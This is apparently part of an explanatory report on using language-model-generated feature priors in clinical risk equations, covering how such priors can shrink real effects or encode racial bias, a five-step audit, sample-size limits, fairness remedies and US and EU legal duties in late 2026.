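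Even a neutral prior is harmless only if it is wide. Suppose the invented kidney hospital measures a new blood marker in its 100 patients, and each increase of one standard deviation truly doubles the odds of kidney injury. The language model has never encountered the marker. Using the earlier formula for a bell-curve prior, and assuming that the hospital's records alone would give the right answer, the estimates are roughly as follows:

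| Prior for the new marker | Fitted coefficient | Estimated change in odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 100% higher |
| Centre 0, width 1 | 0.65 | 92% higher |
| Centre 0, width 0.5 | 0.55 | 74% higher |
| Centre 0, width 0.3 | 0.41 | 51% higher |
| Centre −0.5, width 0.2 | −0.03 | 3% lower |

The second row uses Claude's neutral prior from the hidden-names test, which hardly changes the result. The next two rows use the typical range of Gemini's widths, and the narrower prior makes the marker's effect look much smaller. The last row uses a confident but wrong prior from the language model, that the marker protects patients, and it would lead the hospital to conclude that a valuable test is useless.

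A neutral prior shrinks a real effect more when the feature is membership in a small group. If being Black truly doubled the odds at this hospital, where 20 of the 100 patients are Black, a prior with a width of 0.3 would shrink the estimated increase in odds to about 14%. A prior with a width of 1 would shrink it to about 65%.

Methods that use importance scores have no such neutral answer. In the kidney study, the lowest score means little or no evidence of a link, so it covers both markers that large studies have ruled out and markers that nobody has studied. Both would get a low probability of entering the equation. In LLM-Lasso, an unfamiliar gene would probably get the heaviest penalty, and a filter would drop it. A hospital could avoid this by letting the language model answer "unknown" and giving those features the average score.

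### Do the gaps and the bias affect the same patients?

Gaps in knowledge and social bias probably often coincide, because the groups that medical research has neglected are also subject to widespread stereotypes. If a language model was trained on little text about kidney injury in Indigenous patients, it might rely on general associations between being Indigenous and poverty or alcohol. The prior would then be least reliable for the patients whose own data are too scarce to correct it.

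In the audit of kidney allocation, the models' choices between men and women became more skewed when the models lacked medical information. This is indirect support, because that information was about individual patients rather than a disease.

Other evidence suggests that a language model might be more biased about familiar diseases than obscure ones. Childhood obesity is one of the most studied conditions, yet most of the chatbots in the obesity audit usually picked the Black child. The race adjustment for kidney function also comes from a well-documented field. When much has been written about race and a disease, a model has more outdated or misleading claims to repeat.

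None of the experiments described here measured both knowledge and social bias in the same priors. The hidden-names test can't measure both, because it hides words like "race" and "sex" along with the other names. Zou and Liu note that their audit can't detect discriminatory associations.

A modified version of the test could help show whether the model uses race to fill gaps in its medical knowledge. Researchers could leave the names of demographic features visible and hide the names of clinical features a few at a time. If the model's proposed coefficient for race grew as they hid more names, that would be evidence that it does. They could also ask the model about pairs of diseases, one common and one rare, for which large patient registries already show how risk differs between groups.

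As a precaution that doesn't depend on the result, Capstick and colleagues suggest giving a neutral prior to every feature that is directly or indirectly sensitive to unwanted bias. The language model's prior for race would then not affect the race coefficient, whether that prior reflected prejudice or a lack of knowledge.

A neutral prior for sex would not help if the model's clinical knowledge fit some groups better than others. For example, a language model that had learned about HbA1c and stroke mostly from studies of younger women would propose too small a coefficient for HbA1c in older women.

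## Whether a biased prior can be found before it is used

A hospital can inspect a feature prior before fitting an equation with it. The prior is a list of numbers from the language model, often with a one-sentence reason for each, so a clinician can see a race coefficient of 0.69 and ask for the evidence. A language model that predicts outcomes directly provides no such list.

### Models that clinicians can read

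*Bayesian Priors From Large Language Models Make Clinical Prediction Models More Interpretable*, by Kothari, Bennett and colleagues, describes a project at the University of California, San Francisco to make a prediction model more readable. The model predicts whether heart-failure patients will return to hospital within 30 days. The original version used 3,451 features from 3,210 hospital stays, and the features it relied on most made little sense to clinicians.

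The researchers gave Llama-13B, a small open language model, the column name of each feature and asked whether its relevance was high, medium or low. The prompt included examples with reasons. A hormone that rises in heart failure scored high, and a blood test for prostate disease scored low. They then used the scores as a prior in a method that adds up many small decision trees. A high score made the trees more likely to use a feature, but the patient data could outweigh it.

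The revised model had the same AUC as the original, 78, and clinicians found its main features easier to connect with readmission. A model restricted to the features that Llama scored highest had an AUC of 75, and one restricted to features chosen by clinicians did worst.

The clinicians judged the finished model's main features, not the 3,451 scores behind it. Checking those scores would mean reading thousands of features, which the method was meant to avoid. Kothari and colleagues also reported a single AUC for all patients, although Healthcare Innovation's *Replicating Readmission Reduction Success in the Safety Net* describes worse outcomes among the hospital's Black heart-failure patients than among its patients in general.

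In a follow-up, *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o propose yes-or-no questions about doctors' notes, such as whether a note mentions a history of drug use. Adding four such questions to an existing readmission model raised its AUC from 60 to 64, with a 95% interval of 58 to 70. Four clinicians rated the relevance of the questions at 2.5 out of 3 on average, and that of features from other methods at 2.1 or less.

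Rating a feature's relevance doesn't test whether staff collect the information equally across groups. A clinician can correctly judge that drug use matters for readmission and still not notice that staff ask some groups about drugs more often than others.

The follow-up also checked the language model's proposals against patient data. Feng and colleagues gave GPT-4o a summary of one part of the data when it proposed a question, and used the rest to help decide whether to keep the question. They prove that, with enough patients, this procedure converges on the most predictive questions even if the language model's prior is poor. In a simulation, 400 patients were enough for the procedure to match a model that had the right questions from the start. But the researchers had generated the outcomes, so the records contained no errors that the prior could share.

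### When the prior and the records are wrong together

The main objection to such checks, which Zou and Liu acknowledge, is that a prior biased in the same direction as the patient data will pass them.

Suppose doctors order fewer blood tests after surgery for Black patients, both at the invented kidney hospital and at the hospitals whose studies the language model learned from. Half of Black patients' kidney injuries therefore never enter the records. The hospital tests two equations on 200 more Black patients, 40 of whom develop an injury. One equation uses a prior that reflects the published studies and predicts a 10% risk for each patient. The other predicts the true risk of 20%.

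| | Equation that predicts 10% | Equation that predicts 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted injuries | 20 | 40 |
| Recorded injuries | 20 | 20 |
| Actual injuries | 40 | 40 |
| Log loss against the records | 0.325 | 0.362 |
| Log loss against actual injuries | 0.545 | 0.500 |

The biased equation looks perfectly calibrated when checked against the records, while the correct one seems to predict twice as many injuries as it should. Data from more patients would only make this false conclusion look more certain. The missed-case rate doesn't reveal the bias either, because it doesn't count unrecorded injuries as missed.

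The hospital can avoid this problem only by using outcomes that don't depend on whom doctors chose to test. For example, it could measure creatinine on a fixed schedule in 100 Black patients. If 20 of them had a kidney injury, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from 13% to 29%, which excludes the 10% in the records. Inker and colleagues could find the errors in the kidney equations because they had direct measurements of their participants' kidney function. The hospital could also use dialysis and death, which are hard to overlook, but they are rarer and depend partly on the care a patient receives.

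### An audit in five steps

A hospital could audit a prior with existing techniques:

1. Elicit the prior with and without the demographic features, repeating each prompt about 20 times. If the coefficient for public insurance rises from 0.1 to 0.5 when race is missing from the list, the language model may be using insurance as a proxy. Some change is legitimate, because the correct coefficient for insurance also depends on whether the equation includes race. Repeated answers tend to share their errors, which should make a real shift between two prompts easier to see.

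2. Change the population named in the prompt and nothing else, for instance from "patients at a US hospital" to "Black patients at a US hospital". Each coefficient that changes implies a claim about how the disease differs between populations, and a clinician can look for studies that support it. Some changes will be correct, as with HbA1c and stroke in older women.

3. Compare the signed coefficients with epidemiological estimates. Suppose a large study finds that a group's odds are 1.5 times as high as other patients', with a 95% interval of 1.2 to 1.9. That corresponds to a coefficient of 0.41, with an interval of 0.18 to 0.64, so a proposal of 0.69 needs an explanation. The study should adjust for the same features as the equation. It should also have tested all its participants for the disease, or it may share the language model's error.

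4. Fit the equation with the prior, without it, and with neutral priors for the demographic features alone. Then calculate how much the prior changes each patient's predicted risk, and average the changes by group. In the earlier example, a prior that doubled Black patients' odds moved their predicted risk from 20% to 29%. This comparison needs no new outcomes, so it works even for small groups. It measures how far the prior moves a group's predictions, but not whether the move is right.

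5. Test the equations on patients left out of the fitting, and report calibration and missed cases for each group with 95% intervals. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, define the disparity in missed cases as the largest gap between any two groups. With several small groups, the largest gap will often be wide by chance.

Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) have already compared language models' estimates with published ones. In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, they asked models for the probabilities in 80 published Bayesian networks, in fields from healthcare to finance, such as how likely lung cancer is in a smoker. The answers were closer to the published values than random or uniform guesses were, and combining them with data improved them. Doing better than such guesses is too weak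 a standard for a race coefficient, but the same procedure could test one. Importance scores allow only a weaker comparison because they don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction.

### How many patients the last step needs

Missed-case rates are calculated only from the injured patients in a group, who are far fewer than the group as a whole. The table assumes that one patient in five develops an injury and that the equation misses a quarter of those injuries.

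| Patients in the group | Injured patients | Missed | 95% interval for the missed-case rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 1 | 5% to 70% |
| 100 | 20 | 5 | 11% to 47% |
| 500 | 100 | 25 | 18% to 34% |
| 2,000 | 400 | 100 | 21% to 29% |

Suppose an equation's true miss rates are 25% for injured White patients and 50% for injured Black patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the hospital would need about 58 injured patients in each group, which would require roughly 290 Black patients who were not used in the fitting. If the true rates were 25% and 35%, it would need more than 1,600 Black patients. Hospitals turn to feature priors because they have few patients, but having few patients also gives the priors more influence and makes this check less likely to detect bias.

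Comparing the equation with and without the prior requires fewer patients than comparing two groups of patients, because both versions score the same people. Suppose that adding the prior makes the equation miss six injured Black patients it would otherwise have flagged, and catch no additional ones. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all six would go in the same direction only about 3% of the time. Hospitals that use the same prior could also pool their results, since they share its errors.

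### Remedies

Human review works best for the few coefficients that describe groups of patients, because a clinician can check those against the research even if the prior covers thousands of features. But reviewers who learned from the same papers as the language model may accept the same mistakes, as many doctors did with the race adjustment for kidney function.

If a reviewer rejects a coefficient, the hospital can replace that coefficient's prior with a neutral one and keep the other priors. This is simple in a regression, where race may have a single coefficient, but harder in a model made of decision trees, like the one in San Francisco, because a feature can appear in many trees and combine with other features. In either kind of model, other features can still act as proxies for race.

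With a fairness constraint, training minimises the prediction error while limiting a difference between groups, such as the gap in missed cases. The hospital can apply this constraint even if the scores come from a commercial language model, because it fits the final equation itself.

Post-processing adjusts the predictions after training. For example, the hospital could flag patients from one group at a lower predicted risk. Xian and colleagues developed a version for commercial language models that make the predictions themselves. It trains a small, constrained classifier on the probabilities that the model assigns to its answers. On tabular data with few training examples, this worked better than training a constrained classifier on the original features.

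Both remedies require knowing which group each patient belongs to, at least during training. When that information is missing at prediction time, Xian and colleagues have the language model estimate it. In one prompt, they ask the model for a person's race, given that the person earns more than $50,000. Many hospitals would hesitate to have a language model guess patients' race, even to make predictions fairer.

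A simpler remedy is to instruct the language model to be fair, but one instruction may not be enough. In *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues tested four ways of making direct predictions more equal between men and women, on data about income, credit and health coverage. In an example from one of their prompts, a model told to label women and men as high earners with equal probability still gave that label to 23% of women and 35% of men, a ratio of 0.66. The researchers had a language model rewrite the instruction over 100 rounds, and they report that all four methods could make the rates more equal while keeping overall performance high. An instruction like this could backfire in a prompt for feature priors, because the language model might set the race coefficient to zero regardless of the evidence.

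The choice of fairness measure also determines whether a remedy can correct an error that the prior shares with the records. Cherepanova and colleagues mainly aimed for equal selection rates, which they could calculate without knowing anyone's true outcome, so under-diagnosis can't distort this measure. At the kidney hospital, where both groups have the same true risk, enforcing equal selection rates would help undo the shared error. For breast cancer, it would mean flagging men at the same rate as women. Equalising missed-case rates avoids this problem, but it relies on recorded diagnoses and so can't account for injuries that doctors overlooked. To choose between the two measures, a hospital has to know which group differences are real.

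### Legal duties in December 2026

US law covers the finished equation. A rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, published in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), forbids healthcare providers that receive federal funding to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools". These tools include any automated or non-automated method that supports clinical decisions. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) notes that any provider receiving Medicare payments must comply.

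Since May 2025, these providers have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure a protected characteristic and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

A feature prior is probably not a decision support tool on its own, because nobody consults it about a patient. It matters legally as part of the equation it helped produce. If that equation includes race, sex or age, all the duties apply. If the hospital deletes those features but keeps insurance status and postcode, the general ban still applies, but the duty to identify risky tools may not, because neither feature directly measures race. DLA Piper likewise notes that the rule does not directly address implicit bias.

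The hospital is legally responsible, even if the biased coefficient came from a commercial language model. The HHS Office for Civil Rights, which enforces the rule, explains in *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025) that it regulates how providers use tools, not the tools themselves. For tools that a hospital builds itself, the office suggests that developers document any protected characteristics among the inputs and that staff test whether the output varies with them. The fourth step of the audit would provide much of this evidence. The office also expects closer scrutiny of race than of age, which more often has a clinical purpose.

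In October 2025, a federal court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, but the other provisions remain in force, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). In June 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) promised to keep enforcing the protections concerning race, age and disability.

It is uncertain how strictly HHS will enforce the rule. Before the May 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology reported that HHS had removed several compliance resources from its website and that its enforcement plans had become less clear. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) reports that under Title VI, the civil rights law on race and national origin, HHS no longer treats disparate impact (unequal effects from a policy that looks neutral) as a basis for finding discrimination. Section 1557 relies partly on Title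 VI, so the change could make it harder to challenge an equation that omits race but disadvantages Black patients through insurance status and postcode.

Such an equation could count as high-risk under the European Union's AI Act, for instance if it is medical-device software that needs outside assessment. Developers of high-risk systems will have to examine their training and test data for bias. The Act does not mention feature priors, and a list of coefficients from a language model is not obviously training data, even though it may influence a small equation more than the patient records do. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).
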